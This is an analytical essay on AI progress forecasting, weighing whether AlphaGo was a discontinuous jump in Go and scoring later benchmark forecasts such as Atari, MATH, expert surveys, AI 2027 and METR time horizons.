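Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. On January 27, 2016, the day DeepMind announced AlphaGo, he wrote on Facebook that it had come at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He took AlphaGo as a sign that general AI might be close, though he had not seen Deep Blue or self-driving cars that way. He had told people privately beforehand that a neural network playing Go above the trend would be a warning sign.

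Yudkowsky argued that human masters learn Go largely by intuition, which suggests that the brain's general way of learning happens to work well on it. If an artificial network can learn Go too, and a single network design can learn many old video games, then the brain's method may be simpler than people assumed, and existing algorithms may already share some of its basic features. He also disputed the idea that technology always follows a smooth curve and that new algorithms never produce sudden gains in ability. In his view, AlphaGo departed from that curve even though it did not redesign itself.

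The decade figure is the weakest part of this argument. Yudkowsky credited it to Silver and colleagues, but they had written that people *thought* the feat was at least a decade away, which describes opinion, not a measured trend. They cite three works for it: a 2000 article by Schaeffer, a 2002 review of computer Go by Martin Müller, and the 2014 *Wired* article in which Coulom guessed ten years. A decade from 2000 or 2002 had already passed by 2015, so only the *Wired* article could support the claim that the feat was still a decade away.

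A later version of the argument doesn't need the decade. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a wiki page, quotes Yudkowsky saying that AlphaGo contained very little innovation compared with all the AI technology it relied on, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". Someone could list its technical forerunners and the list would look gradual, but those forerunners would not form a smooth line on a graph of Go-playing ability. So a program that has 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 percent of the final ability. This is a better argument, because it grants what critics usually bring up against him. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, for example, found no genuinely novel insights in AlphaGo's algorithms and credited superb software engineering. (That goes a little too far, since Go programs had never had an evaluation function as good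 as the value network.)

Yudkowsky later wrote that he would not have predicted AlphaGo either, and that he would have lost money betting against the speed of its gains, because reality turned out more extreme than his own side of the debate with Hanson. The event may still be evidence for sudden jumps.

### Brundage's discounts

Shortly before the match with Lee, Miles Brundage, who studies AI policy, responded to claims that AlphaGo was a sudden leap. He thought the program was impressive but argued that the larger context should make it seem at least slightly less sudden. He had publicly disputed Coulom's pessimism well before DeepMind announced AlphaGo.

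He argued that DeepMind had compared AlphaGo with outdated programs. Neural networks had since made both Zen19X and Facebook's darkforest stronger. Measured against Zen19X, AlphaGo's lead shrinks by one rank, or roughly 150 to 230 Elo points.

AlphaGo also took more effort to build than most rival programs. Between 15 and 20 people worked on it, while most rivals had one or two authors. Brundage therefore proposed tracking several states of the art at once, such as the best result from a small team on a small computer and the best from a large team on a large one. On that view, AlphaGo started a new trend line and did not change the old one.

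This description is fair, but it is less helpful to someone who wanted to know in 2014 when the champion would lose. Forecasting that date requires forecasting who will enter the field. Brundage answered that people could have allowed for some improvement beyond the small-team trend in case a big company took an interest. The specialists who said in early 2015 that Google could speed things up had done so. He did not say how large the allowance should have been.

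He also pointed out that AlphaGo was less of a general learner than DeepMind implied, since it used hand-made features and its lead developers knew a great deal about Go. Silver and colleagues report that the policy network received 48 grids of information about a position, many of them hand-coded facts such as how many stones a move would capture. They also trained a version that received only the stones and the order of the most recent moves. AlphaGo with this plainer network won 34 percent of its games against the match version and was about 115 Elo points weaker. With a network that received only the stones, it won 15 percent and was about 300 points weaker. The hand-coded facts in the network's input were therefore worth about half a rank, although the fast playouts also used hand-made patterns.

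Brundage's one clear mistake was to write that AlphaGo without tree search outperformed every existing program that used it, a result he called one of the most interesting findings. The policy network alone beat Pachi but won only 8 percent of its games against Crazy Stone.

### What the extra hardware bought

The reason Brundage stressed most for discounting AlphaGo's advance was its hardware. The largest version used 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs, far more than any earlier Go program. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo on machines of many sizes, and their ratings can be used to check how much the hardware mattered.

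| Player | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen | 8 | none | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | none | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| Fan Hui | | | 2,908 |
| AlphaGo, many machines | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| AlphaGo, many machines | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
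| AlphaGo, many machines (played Fan Hui) | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The AlphaGo versions in the hardware tests had two seconds a move, while the other programs had five. The version with eight GPUs has the same rating in both sets of tests, so DeepMind probably used it to link the two scales. Fan's rating of 2,908 comes from the Go Ratings website and fixes the whole scale.

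The version that played Fan was 1,211 points above Crazy Stone. Running on many machines instead of one accounts for 250 of those points, or 21 percent, and took 22 times as many GPUs and 25 times as many CPUs. Hardware's share is larger if the comparison starts from a smaller machine: 24 percent with four GPUs, 33 percent with two and 79 percent with one. The last figure is misleading. Going from one GPU to two added 557 points, while going from two to four added only 112, so the single GPU probably could not keep up with the 40 search threads that depended on it.

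Brundage correctly noted that additional hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, from amateur to professional strength. But most of that gain came from adding a second GPU.

The other approach is to estimate how much extra hardware would have improved the older programs. At Grace's figure of about 100 points per doubling, Crazy Stone would have needed some 4,400 times its computing power to gain 1,211 points. Distributed AlphaGo had 38 times as many CPUs, which would have added about 520 points, or 43 percent of the gap. This estimate is generous, because Pachi gained less when its developers spread it over separate machines. Crazy Stone could not have used AlphaGo's GPUs, which became useful for Go only once programs had neural networks to run on them.

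So extra hardware accounts for between a fifth and two fifths of AlphaGo's lead in October 2015. Subtracting that and one rank for Zen19X leaves 460 to 810 points, or two to four years of progress at 200 points a year, a reasonable figure for the old trend. Brundage guessed that AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of schedule on reported performance, and the ratings support that.

Hardware had a much larger effect on the publicized match result. On eight GPUs, AlphaGo was rated 18 points below Fan, so a match would have been nearly even, with about a 2 percent chance of AlphaGo winning all five formal games. On 176 GPUs, it was rated 232 points above him, and that chance was about 31 percent.

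The ratings in the table don't reflect the effect of the computing used for training, because every version used the same trained networks. AlphaGo's advantage over darkforest lay in this training computing. Darkforest on 44 GPUs was much weaker than AlphaGo on two, and DeepMind had spent about 26 times as much GPU time on training as Facebook had on each of its networks.

The match against Lee is harder to assess. MIRI reported in its 2016 newsletter that Google had disclosed one reason for AlphaGo's strength in that match, a new chip design that could speed up machine learning about tenfold. DeepMind later rated the version that beat Lee at 3,739, a gain of 599 points in five months. That version ran on 48 of the new chips instead of 176 GPUs. If one chip did the work of ten GPUs, computing power rose by a factor of 2.7, worth perhaps 80 to 150 points, and at least three quarters of the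 improvement would have come from something else.

### AlphaGo Zero and the human games

Brundage also discounted AlphaGo's result because of its training data. It had learned from 160,000 games between strong players on KGS, and he suspected that its strength might depend on them. DeepMind planned to try training a version purely by self-play, and he thought nobody would know whether the human games were necessary until it did.

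Even in 2016 there was reason to doubt that data explained the jump. The KGS games were not new, and the Google group had trained its 2014 network on the same number of them. Data available to everyone can help explain why neural networks worked when they did, but not why AlphaGo was so far ahead of other programs that learned from human games.

DeepMind ran the test in 2017. It gave AlphaGo Zero only the rules, and the program started with random play. Its single neural network produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. It used no playouts. At every move, the program ran a tree search guided by the network. A search finds better moves than the network does alone, so training pushed the network's move probabilities toward the moves that the search had explored most, and its win estimate toward the game's actual result. The improved network then guided the next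 search, which produced better games to learn from.

The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero beat an earlier version of AlphaGo 100–0 after three days of training. That earlier version had beaten Lee Sedol, and it ran on 48 of Google's chips, while Zero used four.

Human games were therefore a shortcut that computing power could replace. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated that the AlphaGo Zero experiment cost about $10 million and noted that it was the largest in AI up to then, some 300,000 times the size of the largest six years earlier. Zero overtook the version that beat Lee about halfway through a run of 4.9 million games. Carey calculates that, at an hour a game, it had by then played for nearly 300 years.

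Carey also says that the original AlphaGo needed about a tenth as many games as AlphaGo Zero, but this leaves out the more than 30 million self-play games used to train the original's value network. With those included, the original used more games than Zero. Each game took far less computation, because the network picked moves without searching, while Zero ran 1,600 simulations for every move. If the games were about equally long, Zero's training games took roughly 250 times as many network evaluations in total as the original's.

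AlphaGo Zero thus removes one of Brundage's reasons for discounting AlphaGo's result and strengthens another. The old trend in Go came from very small projects, while the largest AI experiments were, by the estimate Carey used, doubling in size every three and a half months. Once Go became the subject of one of those experiments, the old rate was little use for predicting further progress in the game.

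### Christiano's count

In September 2021, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had also worked on AI forecasting, discussed the subject at length in writing. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump AlphaGo made and tried to work out its size.

Christiano began with Grace's finding that Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980. In 2012 they were at 4 or 5 amateur dan. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan about four years later was 4 or 5 stones stronger, with one of those stones explained by faster hardware. That is almost exactly the old rate. The best humans were only another stone or two away, so beating them was "really just not a big discontinuity". He added that DeepMind's ability to find an expert who had made a very bad forecast should not carry so much weight.

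He then found that AlphaGo Zero (which he calls AlphaZero) was about 8 stones stronger again, putting it 7 to 10 stones ahead of the trend. He attributed about three of those stones to computing power, which left a lead of roughly six years.

Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in handicap stones. He asked what the history of chess programs would look like if people measured it in pawn handicaps, and said that Elo was the obvious measure. He worried that somebody had picked, in hindsight, the measure that made events look predictable. He also doubted that AlphaGo Zero could be 8 stones better than AlphaGo, and said it would not have shocked him if a perfect player couldn't beat Lee after giving him a nine-stone handicap.

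Christiano replied that by a "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, equal to what one stone is worth among strong amateurs. Grace had also published the trend before AlphaGo existed, so nobody had chosen it with hindsight. But when Christiano redid the calculation in Elo, he moved closer to Yudkowsky's view. DeepMind's ratings put Zero about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano subtracted at least two years for hardware and some more for self-play, which tends to exaggerate differences between the strongest programs. He first estimated that Zero was seven to nine years ahead, then changed this to "probably 10" in a later addition.

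The same calculation for each version of AlphaGo shows when its lead over the trend appeared. The table uses DeepMind's ratings and Christiano's rate of 200 points a year. It uses Crazy Stone's rating of 1,929 as the level of the best programs in March 2012, because they held 6 dan both then and in 2015.

| Version | Date | Rating | Years of progress since 2012, at the old rate | Years that had passed | Years ahead |
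|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,140 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Beat Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Beat professionals online | January 2017 | 4,858 | 14.6 | 4.8 | 9.8 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 16.3 | 5.6 | 10.7 |

By this measure, the version of AlphaGo that Yudkowsky described as a decade ahead was two or three years ahead. A year later his figure was about right. The exact numbers depend on how many Elo points a rank is worth. If the trend is 148 points a year instead of 200, the first version is 4.6 years ahead and Zero is 16.4. At 230 points a year, the first version is 1.7 years ahead and Zero is 8.6.

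Silver and colleagues' handicap games give some idea of how many Elo points a stone is worth. Three free moves raised Crazy Stone's rating by 597 points, Zen's by 525 and Pachi's by 458, or 199, 175 and 153 points a stone. Christiano's 200 is reasonable for Crazy Stone, the strongest of the three. But a stone is worth more Elo points to better players, so a gap of 2,000 points is fewer stones at AlphaGo's level than among amateurs. Yudkowsky was probably right to doubt the 8 stones if he meant stones on a board, and in that case the jump looks larger in Elo, the measure he preferred.

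The ratings may also be too high for the strongest programs. Single-machine AlphaGo was rated 364 points above Crazy Stone with four handicap stones, which implies that it would win 89 percent of such games, but it won 77 percent.

The wiki page that quotes Yudkowsky also raises the question of whether there was a jump inside DeepMind or only in what outsiders could see. Public ratings partly answer this. Between October 2015 and October 2017, AlphaGo gained about 1,000 rating points a year in several steps, five times the old rate. At least after the first announcement, DeepMind's progress looks more like a much steeper trend that flattened toward the end than a single jump.

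### Why a jump in Go might not generalize

The two men ended up with similar numbers but still disagreed about what the numbers meant. Christiano argues that very few people had been trying to build strong Go programs, which left a lot of easy progress for the first well-funded team. He thinks progress becomes steadier as a field starts to matter. An innovation begins small and crude, and by the time it has large effects, many people are spending money on it and it improves in small, fairly predictable steps. Computers, aircraft and solar panels developed this way. Nuclear weapons come closest to being an exception, but even the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that was outspending every other on munitions. Christiano expects advanced AI to arrive through an industry of this kind. He conceded that if AI that improves AI progressed as AlphaGo Zero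 had, the takeoff would be extremely fast.

Yudkowsky distrusts arguments that sensible investors will keep progress gradual. Chinese property shares were falling sharply that week over the troubles of the developer Evergrande, which he had read about several weeks earlier. He argues that if financial markets, with their many participants and low barriers to entry, can react late and all at once, AI companies can too. He also thinks some technologies are worth little until they are complete. A car that can drive itself in 99 percent of situations has almost no commercial value, and having 95 percent of what it takes to build a self-replicating organism produces far less than 95 percent of the effect. He expects general AI to differ from ordinary technologies for reasons like these. Christiano complained that this view made no predictions anyone could check in the near future.

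Chess offers a test of Christiano's explanation. AlphaZero, which used nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero, had a chess rating just below 3,500 when it appeared late in 2017. On the trend in AI Impacts' figures, the best conventional program would then have been near 3,440. AlphaZero was therefore less than two years ahead in chess, while AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead in Go. The ratings come from different sources, and AlphaZero's was read from a small graph, but the contrast is too large for these problems to explain. Programmers had worked on chess for sixty years, which left much less room for a new method to improve play.

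The full history of chess ratings is also smooth. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looks for discontinuities on the Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018, measuring each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. It finds none of more than ten years, and the one that stands out is a four-year jump in 2008. By that standard, the versions of AlphaGo that beat Fan and Lee were roughly as unusual as the 2008 chess jump, and only AlphaGo Zero reaches ten years.

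Two things weaken the chess comparison. Chess programs may already play almost perfectly, which would leave any new method little room to improve. Yudkowsky also remarked that DeepMind was aiming for generality in chess, not the strongest possible program.

It is harder to know beforehand whether a field is neglected. In 2015 few people were working on Go, but machine learning was already crowded and well funded, and AlphaGo belonged to both fields. Developers of rival programs on KGS could not have told from the Go trend that a company with DeepMind's resources had started working on the game. In 2016 Yudkowsky named a similar jump in programming ability as a possible next sign. AI systems have since become very good at programming, but this took several years and many successive models. That is closer to what Christiano expected, though progress was fast.

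### Crossing the human range

The dispute also concerns how long programs take to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best player. If they do it quickly, AI could go from seeming harmless to being unbeatable with little warning. Brundage suspected that people occupy a fairly small part of the range of possible skill levels. He wrote that if the AlphaGo project had started ten or twenty years later, faster hardware might have taken the same algorithms from amateur to superhuman play in one leap.

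Programs took decades to cross the band of human ability in both chess and Go. AI Impacts estimates 49 years for chess, with programs entering the band by 1957, at a rating of about 800, and leaving it in 2006. The starting point is uncertain because it comes from an unsourced graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec. For Go, Grace estimates more than 30 years. The first Go program dates from 1968, programs were better than human beginners by 1987, and AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in 2017. Nobody knows exactly when programs passed the beginners. If they did so in 1968, Go also took 49 years, so the figures give no good reason to think that it was faster than chess.

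Programs covered the last stretch to top human level faster in Go than in chess. A chess rating of 2,200 is about professional level, and at the historical rate of 50 points a year, a program needs 13 years to get from there to Kasparov's peak rating. Go programs went from 6 dan to beating Lee in four years, and made no progress in three of them. Part of the difference is that the gap was smaller in Go. Zen was three to five stones behind the top players, which would have taken three to five years to close at the old rate.

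AlphaGo gained most of its lead over the trend at strengths beyond the human range, between the match with Lee and the end of 2017. Christiano concluded that DeepMind had beaten the best humans only slightly ahead of schedule, but by a huge margin. A forecast of when a program will beat the champion can be nearly right without predicting the size of that margin.

### Bostrom's reaction and the paperback

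Bostrom commented on AlphaGo in *Wired* within days of the announcement. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Google's Go Victory Is Just a Glimpse* (2016) reprints a passage in which he said that AI was making a lot of progress and that Google's technology was "very much continuous with what has been under development for the last several years". According to the article, even he thought it was a good moment to stop and look at how far the technology had come.

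He agrees with Brundage about the techniques, but this doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, who also thought the techniques were mostly old and was struck by the performance. His view also fits poorly with the Go row. If neural networks had been heading this way for several years, then someone forecasting Go in 2014 had reason to look beyond the KGS ranks. The row mentions only tree search and "machine learning techniques", and the chapter describes neural networks mainly as a source of excitement in the 1990s, though it calls them still important.

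The paperback left the table's row on Go unchanged. Its pages carry a production stamp of February 2, 2016, six days after *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) announced the program on Google's research blog. That left very little time to revise a typeset table, and the forecast was not yet false, because AlphaGo had beaten only the European champion. But the Lee match took place in March, and the publisher's Indian catalog dates the paperback, which has an added afterword by Bostrom on recent developments in the field, to July 14, 2016. A reader who counted ten years from then would have expected the champion to lose in 2026.

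Some readers remember the forecast as a success. *Book Review* (2026), a blog post from that April, quotes the whole row as an example of the book's "spot on" predictions, then remarks that AlphaGo achieved mastery at the end of 2016. Even by that late date, less than half of the decade forecast in the row had passed.

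## Forecasts from AI benchmark trends, 2016 to 2026

Bostrom's Go forecast may have missed for reasons specific to Go. In the ten years after AlphaGo, other people made forecasts from measured results, and several gave dates and figures precise enough to score. These forecasts are not a random sample, since people mostly write about the ones that were strikingly right or wrong. Some overestimated progress and others underestimated it, whereas Bostrom's date for Go was too late.

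### Atari scores

Brundage, who had argued that AlphaGo was less of a leap than it seemed, was extrapolating results from Atari games at the time. Researchers tested learning programs on about 50 of these old video games and scaled the scores so that random play counted as 0 percent and a professional games tester as 100 percent. One learning method, with the same settings throughout, learned each game separately and from scratch, and the usual summary was its median score over all the games. The median is safer than an average because a program can score thousands of percent in a few games.

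In April 2016 Brundage plotted the best scores by date and drew two lines through them, one straight and one exponential. In May he forecast a median of 190 to 250 percent by the end of the year. Two papers that DeepMind submitted that autumn had results at roughly the bottom and the top of this range, and he judged the forecast about right. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) puts the best median of 2016 at about 150 percent for a system with the same settings for every game, which is below his forecast range. The figure of about 250 came from a system that its developers had tuned for each game.

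For the end of 2017 he extended the lines by eye again and attached probabilities. He gave an 80 percent chance of a median between 300 and 500 percent, a 60 percent chance of one between 400 and 500 percent, and a 60 percent chance of an average between 1,500 and 4,000 percent. All three forecasts came true. Ape-X reached a median of 434 percent by having many copies of the program play at once and send their most useful experiences to a central learner. But it used far more computing power than earlier systems, and the best result with resources comparable to theirs was 223 percent. Marc Bellemare, the Atari researcher whom Brundage asked to help judge the outcome, thought none of the three would have come true "compute-for-compute".

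A Brier score shows how much that caveat matters. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that didn't. Zero is perfect, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. Brundage's three forecasts score

(0.2² + 0.4² + 0.4²) / 3 = 0.12

which is good. If extra computing power doesn't count, all three were wrong, and the score is (0.8² + 0.6² + 0.6²) / 3 = 0.45, much worse than guessing. Brundage had asked people to allow for AlphaGo's hardware, and his own best forecasts needed the same allowance.

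His other eight forecasts for 2017 have an average score of 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50 percent each time. (He reports 0.22 for all eleven, but the probabilities and outcomes in his review give 0.21.) Some of the eight were too optimistic. He gave a 60 percent chance that speech recognition would be essentially solved and a 70 percent chance of an impressive result in transfer learning, where a program uses what it learned on one task to do another, but neither happened. He blamed the misses on trusting a few bullish experts and on a vague sense of which subfields were "hot".

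Brundage was also too optimistic about Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player has to explore carefully before scoring any points, so a program that learns from points has little to learn from early on. He gave a 70 percent chance that a program would score above 120 percent of the human level by the end of 2017. One run of one program had already done so in 2016, but nobody could repeat the result reliably, and programs passed the mark consistently only in late 2018. He extrapolated his forecasts of median Atari scores from many games, but this forecast was a guess about a single hard game, based on little more than the fact that scores were getting close.

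Eleven forecasts are too few to tell skill from luck. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record*, a review of AI questions on a public forecasting website, covers 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones. It finds that the site's users clearly outperformed naive baselines, and that a worse score of 0.237 had come from a small subset of the questions.

### The expert survey's question about Go

In mid-2016, a few months after AlphaGo beat Lee, Katja Grace and four colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. One milestone was beating the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. For comparison, the question included estimates of about 50,000 games for Lee's lifetime and perhaps 100 million for AlphaGo's self-play. The median answer gave a 50% chance of reaching the milestone within 17.6 years, or by early 2034.

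The question separates skill at learning from the size of a budget. Sixteen months after the survey, AlphaGo Zero passed the version that had beaten Lee after roughly 2.5 million games. This was still about 50 times the human allowance, but one-fortieth of the survey's figure for the original AlphaGo. At that rate of improvement, a program would have met the condition in 2019. No widely reported program did. Laboratories had little reason to try, because extra self-play takes only computing time and a program that used less of it would have won nothing that AlphaGo hadn't. The number of games had fallen because DeepMind wanted a simpler method, and no one was competing to reduce it further.

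Grace and colleagues asked the question again in 2022 and 2023, the second time in a survey of 2,778 researchers. The expected dates for tasks included in both surveys moved about a year earlier on average, but the median date for AI that outperforms people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so the experts were probably reacting more to a single impressive product than to any measured trend.

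The 2016 forecasts have turned out well as a group. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) judged that ten of the milestones had happened by early 2023, when the experts had expected nine. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Moving every forecast later by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and moving every forecast earlier by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29. By this test, the experts' forecasts were not generally too early or too late.

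A commenter on the forum version of Levermore's post thought the experts had been lucky. A more recent group of experts had forecast dates for milestones that AI had already reached when their survey came out, and the commenter saw no reason to think the new experts were worse than the old ones. In reply, Levermore changed two judgments, on StarCraft and on programs that explain their own moves. The changes made the experts' score slightly worse and weakened the conclusion, but did not overturn it.

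Large errors in opposite directions can also cancel out and produce a good total. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave even odds that AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, by about 2050, but by the end of 2025 AI systems were solving most or all of its problems. Respondents also expected programs to beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds by 2019, but programs had not done so by then. An average over 32 milestones hides a 24-year miss on one of them, and Bostrom's row on Go covered only one milestone.

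### The MATH benchmark

In early 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. The best language model answered about 7 percent correctly. A computer science graduate student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40 percent, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored about 90 percent. Accuracy rose very slowly as models grew. The researchers calculated that if that trend continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters (adjustable weights) to reach 40 percent. They called this impractical and concluded that progress would need new algorithms.

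Later that year Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, organized a forecasting contest on MATH and three other benchmarks. The field was a year old, and the forecasters had hardly any earlier scores to go on. Their median forecast for MATH was about 13 percent by June 2022 and about 52 percent by June 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high. At the end of June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a language model that scored 50.3 percent, close to the level forecast for three years later.

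Minerva had 540 billion parameters, or 5.4 × 10^11, about 23 orders of magnitude fewer than the extrapolation called for. Google took an existing language model and trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. It showed the model worked examples so that it would write out its steps before answering. It also had the model attempt each problem many times and took the most common final answer, which raised the score from about 34 percent to 50. This helped because correct attempts agree on one answer, while wrong attempts tend to scatter over many. If a model is right 30 percent of the time and no wrong answer comes up more than 10 percent of the time, the right answer will nearly always win a vote of 64 attempts.

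The two extrapolations failed in the same way as a forecast that Zen would need 20 to 120 times more computing power to match a 9-dan professional. Each tracked only one input, while the researchers who broke the trend improved several others. Hendrycks and colleagues said that new methods would change the outlook, so their calculation was a good argument about what would not work, but it would have been useless for forecasting the date.

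As with MATH, scores on a broad test of knowledge in Steinhardt's contest rose faster than forecast, and scores on a video benchmark were slightly higher than forecast. Progress was slower than expected on the fourth benchmark, which measured how well image classifiers handle pictures altered to fool them.

### A scenario that ran ahead of the benchmarks

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Its near-term forecasts included a score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model receives a real software project and a bug report and has to write a change that passes the project's hidden tests. In August the commenter Aaron Staley noted in the thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) that the scenario called for a score of 85 percent by the end of the month.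 The best score was then 75 percent, up from about 64 when the scenario came out, so it had risen by about 11 of the 21 points needed.

Another commenter in the thread pointed to the length of task that models could complete reliably. One curve in the scenario reached four hours by the end of 2025, at an 80 percent success rate. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 25 minutes at that rate. Greenblatt (2025) made a similar correction in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had seen reasonably compelling arguments that models might complete eight-hour tasks half the time by that August, mainly because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes at a 50 percent success rate. He concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but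 without very large jumps.

Fifteen months later, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported a study by the evaluation nonprofit METR, which found that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by about a factor of two, several months earlier than the scenario had forecast. The scenario forecast progress that was too fast on SWE-bench in 2025 and, on this reading, too slow on research speed in 2026. The two measures need not move together, and a scenario with many figures is unlikely to be early or late on all of them.

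### METR's time horizons

The best-known AI trend of recent years comes from METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and estimated how each model's success rate fell as the tasks got longer. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. People can understand this measure without knowing any particular benchmark.

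The fitted curve has roughly the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is how long a person takes, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is one half. GPT-5's two published figures, 137 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, give a b of about 0.8. On this curve, GPT-5 would still complete about 13 percent of tasks that take a person 23 hours, ten times its horizon. A horizon is therefore not a wall, and models near a given figure fail at some short tasks and succeed at some long ones.

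In March 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet led with a time horizon of 56 minutes. METR (2026) confirms that, in the original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the horizon would have doubled 2.9 times between March 2025 and November 2026, growing by a factor of about 7.2 to a little under seven hours. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimated a horizon of up to 27 hours for the best public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

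Going from 56 minutes to 27 hours takes 4.9 doublings. At seven months each, the trend would have reached 27 hours in January 2028, about 14 months after models did. That is a serious miss as a proportion, because the field did in 20 months what the trend implied would take 34.

The comparison has a large flaw because METR changed the tasks in January 2026, going from 170 to 228 and moving to different testing software. Although the models had not changed, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 percent, the estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. It had also measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

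In its November update, METR again changed the tasks, adding more open-ended ones and ones it estimated would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Results from the old and new sets don't fit on one trend line. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Going from 12 hours to 27 in nine and a half months is a doubling every eight months, less than half the pace METR reports. The harder tasks probably lowered every model's measured horizon. If so, the November figure understates how much models have improved since March 2025.

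Two reanalyses suggest that the trend's doubling time is much more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. Even if the 27-hour figure were 2.3 times too high, the corrected figure of about 12 hours would still exceed the forecast of seven.

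Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether multiplying the time horizon by a given factor is always equally hard. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ very little in difficulty for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, which made progress look faster than it was in those years. They have since advanced through the harder range, and the measured doubling time still shortened.

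Anyone forecasting November 2026 from the January 2026 figures would have had to choose which past period to extrapolate from. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, which METR put at 5.3 hours.

| Models included in the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 36 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | About 90 hours |

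Changing the starting date changes the one-year forecast almost fivefold. METR's figure of 27 hours falls between the first two forecasts, although the new tasks make it a poor test of any of them. Straight-line forecasts from Go results were also sensitive to dates, and moving the last data point by a few months changed them by years.

Cotra faced the same choice in public. On January 14, 2026, she forecast a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. When Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a few weeks later, she called the forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's result for November is close to her first forecast, and at a doubling time of 3.6 months it would grow to about 35 hours by the end of December. Judged by the published number, her revision was less accurate than her first forecast.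 But the revision concerned tasks like those in the old set, and she had warned that METR might be unable to build new ones that could measure such a long horizon, so it may never get a fair test.

### When the score stops measuring progress

OpenAI announced in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified no longer usefully measured leading models. The models had seen some of the problems during training, so they might have memorized the answers. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, for instance by requiring a detail that the bug report never mentioned. The best score had risen from about 75 percent to 81 percent in the preceding six months. Anyone extrapolating from that would have concluded that coding ability was levelling off, but over roughly the same period METR's time horizon for leading models rose by half, from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5.

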